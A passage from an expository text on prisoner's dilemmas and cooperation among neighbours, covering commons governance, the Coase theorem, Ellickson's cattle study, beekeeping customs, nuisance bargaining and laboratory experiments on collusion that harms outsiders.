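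This reward for the official helps solve the problem that Fehr and Gächter's players faced, since he no longer bears the cost of punishing for everyone else's benefit. But it also creates a risk of bribery. An offender facing a fine of 18 would rather pay the official 12 to keep quiet, and the official would earn more than the 9 he would get from the fine. The annual count makes bribery harder, because other farmers can see the cows too.

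Other communities increase the punishment for repeated offences. In some of the Japanese mountain villages that Ostrom describes, guards who caught someone cutting grass or wood out of season could demand cash and saké on the spot. Persistent offenders faced harsher penalties, up to banishment. A mild first penalty makes sense if people sometimes break a rule by mistake or in an emergency, since a village that banished them at once would lose people who normally cooperate.

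### Failures and later tests

Fishermen at Mawelle in Sri Lanka took turns with their nets under elaborate rules but, like many cartels, could not limit how many members they had. People kept adding nets, and each new one gave its owners more turns and left fewer for everyone else. By the early 1970s the village had roughly a hundred nets, far more than it could use economically. The officials who might have enforced a limit didn't.

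Studying only commons that have survived is a poor way to find out what makes them last. Failed commons leave fewer records, and if they also had guards and fines, these can't explain why others survived. Ostrom partly dealt with this by including failures such as Mawelle, none of which had more than three of the eight features. But her sample was small, and cause and effect could run the other way, because villagers who already trust one another may find it easier to set up monitoring.

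Later researchers tested the principles on many more cases. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies and found good support for the principles, though they split three of them in two. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Success and Failure in the Commons*, compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. They found that monitoring mattered more for resources that stay in place, such as forests, while clear rules about who belonged mattered more for those that move, such as fish. Rules that suited local conditions and shared costs in proportion to benefits were important for both kinds of resource. These reviews include failures, but their results still depend on which commons researchers chose to study.

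Random assignment avoids this problem. Tara Slough, Daniel Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of Community Monitoring Improves Common Pool Resource Management Across Contexts*, reported on coordinated trials in six countries. The researchers introduced monitoring in 400 randomly chosen communities and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 took up regular monitoring. On average, people used the shared resource less and were more satisfied with how the community managed it, though the effects were modest. The trials lasted only about a year and tested one principle introduced by outsiders, so they provide little evidence of what a complete set of rules developed by a community itself can do over centuries.

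How a monitor is chosen may also matter. Papamichalis and colleagues cite research on Ugandan farmers' cooperatives in which groups contributed more when they elected their monitor than when researchers assigned one at random.

### Which game are people playing?

An experimenter can set the payoffs in tokens but not how much players care about them. Suppose a conditional cooperator would rather give 20 tokens and earn 32 than keep them and earn 44 at the others' expense. For her, T is lower than R, and four players like her are in a stag hunt. A player who understands the game and writes zero in every row is in a prisoner's dilemma. If 19 percent of people are free riders, about 57 percent of randomly formed groups of four will contain at least one. Most groups are therefore in a mixture of the two games, and if players lose patience with the free rider, contributions fall.

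People who give don't seem to decide by weighing up everyone's income. If they did, many more should give when the return per token in the token game rises from 0.4 to 0.7, because a player would then need to value another person's token at only a seventh of her own, instead of half. Yet *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) found that higher returns did not raise contributions when people played once. This is easier to explain if people want to do their share, or give what they think others expect, than if they add up the gains. It could also be that they haven't understood the payoffs.

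Fines can make even selfish people cooperate by making defection less rewarding. A player who expects three punishment points for free riding will earn 30.8 by keeping his tokens and 32 by giving them. Likewise, a farmer in Törbel who expected a large enough fine had no reason to send an extra cow. Neither is in a prisoner's dilemma any longer, because T is now lower than R. The success of places like Törbel therefore shows that people can sometimes remove the gain from defecting, not that they cooperate despite it. Even this assumes that there was a gain to begin with, and nobody measured what a sixteenth-century farmer would have gained from one more cow.

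But someone still has to impose the fines, and a sense of fairness may matter here even among people who respond mainly to sanctions. In 2010 Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld reported on 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. They used an experiment to measure conditional cooperation in each group and compared the results with the state of its forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, partly because these people spent more of their own time on patrol.

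## When are neighbours who affect each other in a prisoner's dilemma?

Neighbours can affect each other without sharing a pasture or a forest. An owner's rents depend partly on how the owner next door looks after his property, because tenants consider the street as well as the building. Davis and Whinston's *The Economics of Urban Renewal* (1961) uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain how a city block can decay even though all its owners would profit from rebuilding it.

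In their example, two owners have outdated apartment buildings side by side. Each also holds corporate bonds worth exactly what a new building would cost, and earns an average of 4 percent on the old building and the bonds together. To rebuild, an owner has to sell the bonds. Here are the average returns in percent, with the first owner's written first:

| | Second owner rebuilds | Second owner doesn't rebuild |
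|---|---|---|
| **First owner rebuilds** | 7, 7 | 3, 10 |
| **First owner doesn't rebuild** | 10, 3 | 4, 4 |

If neither owner rebuilds, each still earns 4 percent. If both do, each has a modern building in a good street and earns 7 percent. If only one rebuilds, the other earns 10 percent. His tenants can park on the street more easily because the new building has its own parking, and better-off families move in next door. He can raise his rents as the leases run out without spending anything. The owner who rebuilt earns only 3 percent, because prospective tenants also see the old building next door, and he has to charge less than he could elsewhere. T is 10, R is 7, P is 4 and S is 3, so neither owner rebuilds.

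The figures, which Davis and Whinston made up to illustrate the argument, imply a very strong neighbourhood effect. Suppose each owner has $100,000 in his building and $100,000 in bonds, both earning 4 percent, or $8,000 a year in total. If only his neighbour rebuilds, an owner's income rises to $20,000. The bonds still pay $4,000, so the old building must now earn $16,000, four times as much as before. Profits can rise faster than rents, since the owner's costs stay the same, but a fourfold rise is still a lot to expect from easier parking and richer neighbours.

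They acknowledged that the effect has to be "sufficiently strong" and thought this unlikely to be true of all city property. With weaker effects, the owners are in a different game:

- If the owner who didn't rebuild earned 6 percent instead of 10, they would be in a stag hunt. Each would rebuild if he was sure the other would.
- If the owner who rebuilt alone earned 5 percent instead of 3, they would be in a game of chicken. Each would rebuild if he was sure the other wouldn't.
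- If both of these were true, each owner would rebuild whatever the other did.

Davis and Whinston called an area blighted only if its owners would not rebuild separately, some form of coordination would get it rebuilt, and the benefits would exceed the costs. A street's appearance therefore doesn't show which game its owners are in. A shabby street may not meet these conditions because its tenants can't afford anything better, and even a pleasant street may meet them.

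Two owners could agree to rebuild, or one could buy the other out, but this is harder with many owners. Suppose a developer needs twenty lots and can pay $1 million above their ordinary price. The owners could each ask for an extra $30,000, or $600,000 in total. But an owner who asks for an extra $100,000 will get it if few others do the same. The developer can afford five such owners, but a sixth would push the total above $1 million and end the project. Davis and Whinston described this as another prisoner's dilemma, though it is closer to the problem of the footbridge, because an owner whose high price would end the project does better to ask for less.

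To prevent decay, they proposed codes requiring minimum repairs if perhaps 80 to 90 percent of a district's owners agreed. Where decay had already set in, they wanted cities to be able to force owners to sell. Reasoning like theirs supported clearance programmes that moved many tenants out of their homes.

### Harm in both directions and harm in one

The two owners affect each other, but many quarrels between neighbours are about harm that only one of them causes. Suppose that making noise is worth 3 to the person who makes it and costs the neighbour 5. If both neighbours like to make noise, their payoffs are as follows:

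| | Second neighbour is quiet | Second neighbour is noisy |
|---|---|---|
| **First neighbour is quiet** | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| **First neighbour is noisy** | 3, −5 | −2, −2 |

T is 3, R is 0, P is −2 and S is −5, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each neighbour is 3 better off making noise whatever the other does, but both would prefer an evening when neither makes noise to one when both do.

More generally, if noise is worth g to its maker and does the neighbour h of harm, then T = g, R = 0, P = g − h and S = −h. Making noise is dominant whenever g is above zero, and both neighbours are better off quiet than noisy whenever h is greater than g. They are in a prisoner's dilemma when **0 < g < h**. If noise is worth 5 and does only 3 of harm, each gets 2 when both are noisy and nothing when both are quiet, so both prefer the noise.

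Two neighbours who differ are in a prisoner's dilemma only if each loses more from the other's noise than they gain from their own. Suppose one of them is a little deaf and loses only 1 when the other is noisy. She gets 3 − 1 = 2 when both make noise, so she would reject an agreement that both be quiet, however much her neighbour wanted it. The two are then not in a prisoner's dilemma, even though each harms the other.

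Now suppose that only one neighbour makes noise and the other is already quiet. The noise benefits the first by 3 and harms the second by 5. It is wasteful, because together they lose 2, but this is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would be better off if both cooperated. Here, silence would leave the noisy neighbour 3 worse off. Two drummers could both gain by agreeing to be quiet, but a drummer has no reason to make that agreement with someone who is already quiet. The quiet neighbour has to offer something else or find a way to make the drummer stop.

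### Coase's rancher and farmer

The harm from a smoking factory goes one way, from the factory to its neighbours. Before 1960, most economists thought the government should tax the factory, make its owner pay for the damage or keep it out of residential areas. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that these measures often led to bad results, because stopping one person from harming another also harms the first. He therefore called the problem "reciprocal". Guerra-Pujol (2025), in *Coase's Fable*, describes this idea as an axiom or truism.

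Coase's use of "reciprocal" is easy to confuse with harm in both directions. In one of his examples, an English case of 1879, a doctor sued the confectioner next door. The confectioner had used one of his two large mortars in the same place for more than sixty years. The noise bothered the doctor only after the doctor built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen and couldn't hear his patients' chests. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase pointed out that the noise would have disturbed nobody if the doctor had built his room elsewhere, so both men had caused the problem. But the doctor's work didn't disturb the confectioner, so the two were not in a prisoner's dilemma.

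His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and eat crops worth $1 a ton.

| Steers in the herd | Total damage | Damage added by the last steer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

Suppose each steer earns the rancher $2.50 and he has room for three. If the law makes him pay for the damage, he keeps two, because a third would earn him $2.50 and cost him $3 in damages. If he doesn't have to pay, he will keep all three unless the farmer pays him not to. The farmer would pay up to $3 to be rid of the third steer, and the rancher would accept anything above $2.50. The farmer won't pay enough to get rid of the second, which does only $2 of damage. The rancher ends up with two steers under either law, which gives him and the farmer the highest combined income, and the law affects only how that income is divided between them.

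Sometimes it is cheaper for the victim to avoid the harm. In another of Coase's examples, a farmer makes a $2 profit from a field, before counting the $3 of damage that cattle do there. If the rancher had to pay for the damage, he could offer the farmer $2.50 to leave the field unplanted, and both would gain.

George Stigler, who studied secret price cuts in cartels, named this argument the Coase theorem. It holds that if rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, people will reach the efficient result whoever initially holds the rights. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, calls it one of the most influential and controversial ideas in economics since the Second World War. Coase himself thought the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. People have to find out whom to deal with, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it, and he wrote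 that the costs of doing all this are often high enough to prevent a deal.

When bargaining is easy, it can solve both noise problems. If only one neighbour makes noise, the other can pay them 4 to stop, and each gains 1. If both make noise, they can sign an agreement to be quiet, and each gains 2 without any payment. Both solutions assume that people keep their promises or that someone can make them.

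### Bargains that people can break

Eastman (1996), in *How Coasean Bargaining Entails a Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued that a bargain of Coase's kind is itself a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by breaking it. He used a rancher who promises to build a fence and a farmer who promises to pay for it, but the one-way noise problem works in the same way. Suppose that the noisy neighbour promises to be quiet tonight and the other promises to pay 4. The noisy neighbour's payoff comes first:

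| | Other neighbour pays | Other neighbour doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Noisy neighbour keeps quiet** | 4, −4 | 0, 0 |
| **Noisy neighbour makes noise** | 7, −9 | 3, −5 |

The noisy neighbour gains 3 by making noise whether or not the other pays, and the other saves 4 by not paying whether or not the noise stops. Yet both would be better off keeping the bargain than having none. Their promises have therefore put them in a prisoner's dilemma that they were not in before.

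The same is true of any sale in which the buyer could fail to pay and the seller could fail to deliver, yet most sales go through. Eastman notes that the incentive to cheat disappears if the two sides can exchange at the same moment or sue for a broken promise. A neighbour can't deliver a month of quiet all at once, but the two neighbours can renew the deal every night and end it for good if either cheats. The noisy neighbour will then keep the bargain if their discount factor is at least 3/4, and the paying neighbour if theirs is at least 4/5, by the formula for grim trigger.

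The two ways of cheating also have different effects. If the noisy neighbour keeps quiet and the other doesn't pay, the wasteful noise has still stopped, and only the noisy neighbour, who trusted the promise of payment, loses. If the other pays and the noise continues, the result is wasteful as well as unfair.

Eastman was mainly interested in how people use the two ideas. They tend to cite Coase's theorem against government intervention and the prisoner's dilemma in favour of it. Because the payoffs have the same form, he argued, we can't determine by logic which lesson applies. That depends on whether the people involved can make agreements that hold, which is an empirical question.

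Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García asked what would happen if Tucker's prisoners could bargain, with the freedom to talk, make enforceable promises and threaten each other credibly. An enforceable agreement to stay silent would save each of them a fine of one unit. Without enforcement, talking wouldn't help, because each would still gain by confessing.

Even if an agreement could be enforced, the prisoners might fail to reach one. Either could refuse to sign unless the other paid him, and the other would be willing to pay almost one unit, since he would lose a whole unit if both confessed. If both insist on being paid, neither signs. Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García therefore treat bargaining with threats separately from bargaining without them. They also consider uncertainty, discounting and the prosecutor, who would lose by any such deal. They argue that under some conditions the dilemma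 refutes Coase's theorem.

The theorem is about people who can make binding agreements, which the standard dilemma rules out. Both can be correct, so "refutes" seems too strong. The useful question is which case real neighbours resemble.

### Straying cattle in Shasta County

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson looked for a real instance of Coase's example. In most of Shasta County, in northern California, the range is "open", which means roughly that a rancher need not pay when his cattle stray by accident onto unfenced land. Since 1945 the county's elected board has been able to "close" the range in particular areas, which makes ranchers liable there, and by the 1980s it had done so dozens of times. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson 1986) reports what he learned there, mostly from interviews in 1982.

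He found, as Coase's theorem predicts, that changes in the law did not affect things like the quality of fences. But people mostly ignored the law instead of bargaining around it the way Coase's rancher and farmer do. Of 25 landowners he asked, 21 knew whether their land was in open or closed range, though hardly any knew the rules in detail. The insurance adjusters who settled damage claims knew less than the landowners. Learning and enforcing the law cost more than most damage was worth.

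Nearly everyone accepted that a rancher should keep his animals off other people's land, even in open range. One cattleman compared letting cattle eat a neighbour's grass to sitting down uninvited to a dinner the neighbour's wife had cooked. When cattle got out, the victim was supposed to phone the owner, help him collect them and put up with minor damage. Ranchers sometimes fed a neighbour's stray for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, without asking to be repaid.

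Cooperation between two ranchers works much like cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since either one's cattle may stray and each saves trouble by being careless. A farmer with no cattle can be harmed by a rancher's strays but can't offer to keep in cattle of his own in return. But he and the rancher also deal with each other over water, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, and they expect to go on doing so for years. Ellickson found that people kept a rough mental account of who owed whom across all these dealings, so a farmer could tolerate a rancher's stray cattle in return for help with water.

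Some people preferred being owed to being repaid. A landowner whom Ellickson calls Larry Brennan lost $300 to $500 worth of hay to the cattle of a rancher he calls Frank Ellis. Ellis offered Brennan hay from his own barn, but Brennan declined, partly because he thought he would have more influence over Ellis if Ellis owed him.

Neighbours punished careless ranchers in stages, as in the commons that Ostrom studied. They began with gossip, which was usually enough. If it failed, they might drive the cattle to a place that was very inconvenient for the owner to reach, or threaten to kill the animals. Six landowners told Ellickson they had made such threats, and he learned the names of two people who had shot trespassing cattle, which is a crime in California. Almost nobody sued. In most years the county's courts received no claims for damage by straying livestock, and one insurance adjuster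 could not remember any claim by a rancher in twenty years.

The exceptions also fit the theory of repeated games. Ranchers who let their herds roam the mountains in summer had fewer and shorter dealings with the people their cattle bothered, and took less care. Ellis had lived in the county for only about ten years and didn't seem to mind what anyone said about him. Neither gossip nor his neighbours' complaints to the cattlemen's association had any effect on him.

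Ellickson studied one rural area, relied largely on what people told him about their own good behaviour, and didn't measure what each rancher would have saved by being careless. A rancher who would feel like an uninvited dinner guest may not be tempted to be careless, in which case T is lower than R and he isn't in a prisoner's dilemma. Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, considers disputes over straying animals in Britain and its former colonies from the seventeenth to the nineteenth century. He calls Coase's and Ellickson's accounts flawed, and objects that both explain behaviour by rational calculation.

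### Beekeepers and orchard owners

Neighbours can also benefit each other without being paid. In 1952 the economist James Meade gave the example of an apple grower and a beekeeper, whose bees feed on the blossom and pollinate the trees. *The Fable of the Bees Revisited* (Muth, Rucker and colleagues, 2003) explains that Meade and later Francis Bator assumed that the two don't do business with each other. Meade and Bator concluded that there would be too few apple trees and bees, since neither producer would consider the benefit to the other.

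Cheung (1973), in *The Fable of the Bees*, found that growers and beekeepers in Washington State had been making contracts for years, some written and some oral. Growers who needed pollination rented hives, and beekeepers paid for access to crops that gave plenty of honey. Muth and colleagues credit him with showing that these markets exist and work well. These markets have since become very large. According to the BBC's *What can bees teach economists about how markets work?*, beekeepers move 85 percent of the two million commercial hives in the United States from crop to crop, starting each spring in California's almond groves.

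Beekeepers and growers can do business easily because a beekeeper can take the hives elsewhere if the grower doesn't pay. Apple blossom also yields very little honey, so the grower gets most of the benefit in Meade's example.

The growers' relations with one another are closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because bees rented by one grower also pollinate neighbouring orchards. Suppose that a set of hives costs 5 and adds 4 to the value of the renter's crop and 4 to the value of the neighbour's. If both growers rent hives, each gains 3. If only one does, that grower loses 1 and the other gains 4. If neither does, neither gains. Each would therefore rather rely on the other's bees.

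In a passage that Econlib quotes, Cheung noted that growers can reduce the spillover by placing their hives carefully. If a set of hives adds 6 to the crop of the grower who rents it and only 2 to the neighbour's, renting is the better choice whatever the neighbour does, and the dilemma disappears. Otherwise, Cheung expected each grower to rent too few hives unless something restrained them. Growers could have signed contracts fixing the number of hives for each orchard, but he found none.

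Growers and beekeepers told him that a "custom of the orchards" made them unnecessary. During pollination, each owner was expected to keep or hire as many hives per acre as neighbours with the same kind of trees. An owner who fell short got a reputation as a bad neighbour and could expect the others to make life inconvenient. Like the ranchers, the owners repaid each other in kind, bees for bees, so they didn't have to work out what each neighbour's bees were worth. It is also easy to check whether neighbours follow the custom, because hives are hard to hide.

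So the same growers paid beekeepers money under contracts but relied on custom with one another. This suggests that neighbours don't always avoid formal bargains and may choose whichever arrangement is cheaper. But Cheung's evidence for the custom is what people in the trade told him, and he didn't measure how often growers broke it.

### Bargaining for money

Neighbours who can't rely on goodwill may still be able to buy and sell their rights, as Coase suggested the doctor and the confectioner could. In 1999 the legal scholar Ward Farnsworth published a study of twenty American nuisance cases, which are lawsuits over such things as noise, smells and blocked light. In each, a court had either ordered one neighbour to stop or refused to. If the loser valued the right more than the winner did, the loser could have offered to buy it. Farnsworth interviewed the lawyers and found that the neighbours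 hadn't bargained after judgment in any of the cases. The lawyers generally thought the neighbours wouldn't have bargained if the other side had won, either. They said the neighbours disliked each other too much by then, and that many disliked the idea of trading such rights for money.

Twenty cases is a small sample, and neighbours who bargain well rarely go to court, let alone wait for a judgment. In some cases the winner may also have valued the right more than the loser did, so there was no deal to make. But the study undermines the idea that a court's decision is only the starting point for a bargain.

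Strangers in a laboratory do much better. Bar-Gill and Engel (2016), in *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights*, paired students in Hamburg and gave each 40 units of money. An object was worth 30 units to one student and nothing to the other. The student who had no use for it named a price, which the other could only accept or refuse. In one version, the student naming the price owned the object and offered to sell it. In another, the student who valued the object already had it, but the other could take it away and asked for money not to. In a third, the experimenters destroyed the object unless the two agreed who should have it. Contracts were free and always enforced, so nobody could cheat as they can in Eastman's table.

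If people cared only about money, the first student would ask for just under 30 units and the second would always accept. The average demand was about 21 units from students who owned the object and 20 from those who could take it. The second student refused 8 of 36 offers in each of these versions, and the results of the third were similar. So property rights made little difference to whether the students reached a deal, though with only 36 pairs in each version the experiment could have missed a modest effect. When students first had to earn the object by counting the ones in tables of ones and zeros, 83 percent of pairs reached a deal if the seller owned it and 64 percent if the other student had it and could lose it. This difference was only weakly significant.

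None of these pairs was in a prisoner's dilemma, since only one of the students could harm the other. Even with bargaining over this one-way harm made as easy as possible, roughly a quarter of worthwhile deals failed, usually because one student asked for more than the other thought fair. Across all the versions in which one student could take the object, 39 pairs failed to agree. In 27 of those pairs, the student took the object even though it was worth nothing to that student.

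## Who is missing from the table, and what changes when they are counted?

When two neighbours agree to stop making noise, both are better off and probably nobody else minds. Two well owners who agree to pump less are also both better off, but their customers then pay $60 a gallon instead of $40. The payoffs T, R, P and S come in the same order in both cases because they cover only the two players. They leave out outsiders, the people who are affected by a game but have no row or column in its table.

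*Not 'Just the two of us'* (Van der Iest, Dijkstra and Stokman, 2011) compares a price cartel with a fishery. Companies in the cartel are tempted to cut their prices, fishermen are tempted to exceed their quotas, and the players' payoffs may be identical in the two cases. But consumers gain when the companies defect and lose when the fishermen do, because the stock of fish shrinks. Mutual cooperation is always Pareto-better than mutual defection for the players, but it may not be once we count everyone.

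### The prosecutor and the public

In Tucker's story, somebody has to pay the reward and collect the fines. If this is the public treasury, we can give it a column of its own:

| | First man | Second man | Treasury | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither confesses | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first confesses | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 |
| Both confess | −1 | −1 | +2 | 0 |

The treasury gains whatever the prisoners lose together. Once the treasury is counted, mutual silence is no longer Pareto-better than mutual confession, because it costs the treasury two units. Luce and Raiffa's version is different, since the state has to pay to keep men in prison.

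Guerra-Pujol and Martínez-García argue that the prisoner's dilemma has at least three players, because the prosecutor sets the payoffs. The biologist Richard Dawkins compared this role to a banker's, but the prosecutor isn't neutral. He wants confessions, so he makes each prisoner a tempting offer and keeps the two from making offers to each other. They think that if the law forbade the prosecutor's offers, the prisoners would be less likely to confess and probably better off going to trial.

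They also describe the prosecutor's two deals as Coasean bargains, and conclude that the deals refute Coase's theorem because they leave both prisoners worse off. But the theorem is about the combined result for everyone involved in the bargain, which with Tucker's payoffs is zero whatever the men do. The prisoners' loss alone therefore can't show that the bargains were inefficient.

The public also has an interest, which may differ from the prosecutor's. If the men are guilty, most people would want them to confess. But the payoffs don't depend on guilt, so the offer gives innocent men the same incentive to confess.

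Suppose that convicting two guilty men is worth 1 to the public and convicting two innocent men is worth −10. This ratio echoes the jurist William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If the offer always produces confessions, and the men would otherwise go free, it benefits the public only when the chance they are guilty exceeds 10/11, or about 91 percent. Whether the public should want the prisoners to be in a dilemma therefore depends on how often the police arrest the right people.

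### The well owners' customers

The town's customers gain whenever they pay less for water than it is worth to them. Someone would pay almost $120 for the first gallon, while the last gallon sold is worth only its price to the buyer. When the firms sell Q gallons, the average gain per gallon is therefore Q/2 dollars, and the customers' total gain, which economists call consumer surplus, is Q²/2. Adding it to the firms' profits gives the following weekly amounts in dollars, apart from the row for gallons:

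| | Both firms make 30 | One makes 30, the other 40 | Both make 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallons sold | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Price per gallon | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Firms' combined profit | 3,600 | 3,500 | 3,200 |
| Customers' gain | 1,800 | 2,450 | 3,200 |
| **Total** | **5,400** | **5,950** | **6,400** |

The outcome that earns the firms the most is the worst of the three for the town as a whole. If one firm breaks the agreement and makes 40 gallons, the firms together lose $100 and the customers gain $650. Most of the customers' gain is money they would otherwise have paid the firms, since they save $10 on each of the 60 gallons they were already buying. The town as a whole gains $550 because the ten extra gallons are worth that much to the people who buy them and cost nothing to pump.

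Even when two firms compete, the town gets less than the best possible total. If the water were free, customers would take 120 gallons, and the total would be $7,200.

Competition isn't Pareto-better than collusion, though, because each firm earns $200 less. With the customers counted, none of the possible outcomes is Pareto-better than any other. To say the town is better off when the firms compete, we have to add up different people's gains and losses and treat a dollar as equally important to everyone. When the cartel breaks down, the customers gain $1,400 and the firms lose $400. Someone could still prefer the cartel if they thought a dollar mattered more than three and a half times as much to the owners as to the customers. This is hard to believe about most companies, but easier about poor coffee growers who sell to rich countries.

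Coase's argument suggests that the customers could pay the firms to compete. An offer of $400 a week would cover the firms' losses and leave the customers $1,000 better off. But if there are a thousand customers, each has to pay 40 cents, and each would rather let the others pay. The customers are in the same position as Olson's car buyers. So the firms can cooperate with each other more easily than the customers can.

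### A ditch that floods someone else

Cooperation to provide a shared good can also hurt people outside the group. Draining their meadow costs Hume's two neighbours £100 and adds £160 to the value of the hay, so together they gain £60. Suppose the water runs onto a third neighbour's field and does £80 of damage. Draining the meadow then leaves the three of them £20 worse off in total, so it would be better if each owner waited for the other to dig and the meadow was never drained.

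The water could also help someone. Suppose that the ditch costs £180 and that a miller downstream would gain £50 from the extra water. The two owners would lose £20 by draining their meadow, so they would sensibly leave it wet, even though the three people together would gain £30 from the ditch. The ditch isn't dug, although neither owner is free-riding on the other. A group that has solved its own free-rider problem can therefore still provide too much or too little of a good.

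### A dilemma that society wants to keep

If collusion harms customers more than it helps firms, society has a reason to keep the firms in their dilemma. The philosopher Joseph Heath defends a similar view in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). Firms would generally prefer a truce to a price war, but society denies them one because competition brings prices closer to what goods cost to make. Heath argues that only the benefit to other people justifies managers' efforts to beat their rivals, so managers should not profit in ways that destroy that benefit, such as by polluting or misleading customers.

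In *Competition as a socially desirable dilemma*, the legal scholar Christoph Engel asks how far society can rely on the dilemma without help from the law. If the well owners met only once and competed on price, they would give their water away, and the town would reach the full $7,200. Engel adds that firms may have even more reason to compete if customers can defend themselves, the harm is obvious and most people disapprove of cartels.

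He also lists reasons to doubt this happy result, including limited capacity and repeated meetings. A firm may also raise its prices first, accepting a limited risk that its rivals will exploit it, in the hope that they will raise theirs too. Researchers can study in the laboratory whether a cartel's members feel restrained by the harm they do.

### Do people hold back when cooperation hurts someone?

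Theories of social preferences make different predictions about whether harm to outsiders discourages collusion. Someone who cares about other people's incomes should be less willing to collude when it makes a third person poorer. But harming outsiders together might also bring the players closer. A member of the cartel for lysine, an animal feed additive, was recorded saying, "Our competitors are our friends. Our customers are the enemy."

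Some experiments found that harm to an outsider had little effect on cooperation. In 2011 Engel and Zhurakhovska tested this with a game that never mentioned prices or cartels, so that people wouldn't think about the law. Players cooperated about as often when it hurt a third participant as when it didn't. Among players with similar expectations about their partner, cooperation was more common when it hurt the third participant. Making the gains from cooperation uncertain, as the risk of prosecution does for a real cartel, reduced cooperation only slightly.

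Engel and Zhurakhovska later reported the opposite in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities* (2014), finding that harm to outsiders significantly reduced people's willingness to cooperate with a partner they expected to cooperate. They concluded that only guilt could explain this, and that players felt it most when they made money at the outsider's expense.

Haucap, Heldman and Rau (2022), in *Gender and Cooperation in the Presence of Negative Externalities*, obtained a similar result in a larger, preregistered experiment. Two players each chose a high or low price once. They earned €14 each if both chose the high price and €10 each if both chose the low one. If only one chose the high price, that player earned €8 and the other €16. A third person had €6 and made no decisions. In one version, this person lost €3 if both players chose the high price, and in the other, they lost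 nothing. Players chose the high price 52 percent of the time when it was harmless and 38 percent when it could do harm.

Most of this drop came from women, whose rate fell from 52 to 32 percent. The men's rate fell only from 51 to 46 percent, which could easily be due to chance. Women who scored high on a questionnaire about guilt and shame held back the most. But the evidence that women and men responded differently is fairly weak, since the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level.

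In this game, cooperation raised the three people's combined income from €26 to €31, even after counting the harm. The players who held back from cooperating were therefore not trying to maximize that total. They seem to have objected to taking money from someone who couldn't do anything about it.

Van der Iest and his colleagues' findings are harder to interpret. The payoffs were $5 for T, $3 for R, $1 for P and $0 for S.

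Van der Iest and colleagues had 176 students in South Carolina play the prisoner's dilemma once, in four versions that differed only in whether there was an outsider and how the outsider was paid. Cooperation was 30 percent with no outsider and 39 percent with an outsider who received $2 regardless of the players' choices. It was 18 percent when the outsider gained from defection and 29 percent when the outsider gained from cooperation. Only the gap between 39 and 18 percent was statistically significant. The students may have been more willing to defect for the outsider's sake than to cooperate for it because the outsider's gain gave them an excuse to do what paid them more.

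A follow-up in Groningen, with imaginary payoffs, again found no overall effect. But people who showed more concern for others on a separate test cooperated more when this helped the outsider, and competitive people defected more when defecting helped the outsider. An average can therefore hide opposite reactions, though this analysis used only the 73 students who had answered every question about the rules correctly.

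### Collusion that grows stronger

Johnsen and Kvaløy (2018), in *Conspiracy Against the Public*, studied players who met repeatedly, as the members of a cartel do. At the University of Stavanger, 120 students played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. After each round, there was a 75 percent chance of another with the same partner. T was 50, R was 40, P was 25 and S was 12, so grim trigger could sustain collusion if the chance of another round was at least 40 percent. For half of the students, each defection also sent 25 units to the student organisation, which provides services to everyone at the university, so the organisation got nothing if both players colluded.

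Standard theory predicts less collusion among students who care about the organisation. Suppose a student values a unit that goes to the organisation a fifth as much as one that goes to her. Her T rises to 55 and her P to 35, so the threshold rises to 15/20, or 0.75, which is exactly the chance of another round. If she cares any more than this, grim trigger can't keep her from defecting.

At first the students behaved roughly as this predicts. In the opening round of their first game, 35 percent colluded when it cost the organisation money and 55 percent when it didn't. With experience, the order reversed. Over all rounds, the rates were 48 percent with the harm and 37 percent without it. This difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the students and between the games, it rose to 14 percentage points and was significant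 at the 1 percent level.

They explain the reversal with a theory by Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt, who had found that a gift created a stronger sense of obligation when returning the favour hurt a third party. A student who expects her partner to put the organisation first is pleasantly surprised when he colludes. She then cares more about his income, which makes their collusion harder to break up.

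The result needs confirmation because each version had only three sessions, and the 20 students in a session kept meeting one another, so one cooperative group could have influenced many of the later games. The statistical tests accounted for repeated choices by the same student but not for this influence, so they may make the result look more certain than it is. The students who could harm the organisation also included more women (67 percent against 50), but if women are more reluctant to do harm, this should have reduced collusion.

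### Distant victims and rival groups

Delaney and Jacobson (2013), in *Those Outsiders*, found that it mattered who the victims were. Their players contributed tokens to a common fund in groups of four. A token was worth 2 cents to a player who kept it, but 1 cent to each of the four if the player contributed it. In some rounds, each token contributed also took 3 cents from each of two outsiders. Contributing a token then earned the group a net 2 cents and cost the outsiders 6, much as a dam might help the village that builds it but do more damage downstream.

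Players gave 47 percent of their tokens when there were no outsiders, 25 percent when the outsiders were members of other groups in the same room, and 43 percent when the outsiders were in another room. The difference between 47 and 43 percent was not significant. Players in the same room knew they might be another group's outsiders, so they may have given less because they could imagine being harmed themselves.

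When the researchers let the players take turns at receiving 3 cents a token instead of 1, the players whose turn it wasn't gave about as much whether or not there were outsiders. They also gave more to people who had been generous to them earlier. Outsiders couldn't return favours, so they had no part in this exchange.

Here are the main comparisons, with the share of tokens given as the measure of cooperation in Delaney and Jacobson's experiment:

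| Experiment | Who loses when players cooperate | Cooperation without harm | Cooperation with harm | Effect of cooperation on everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
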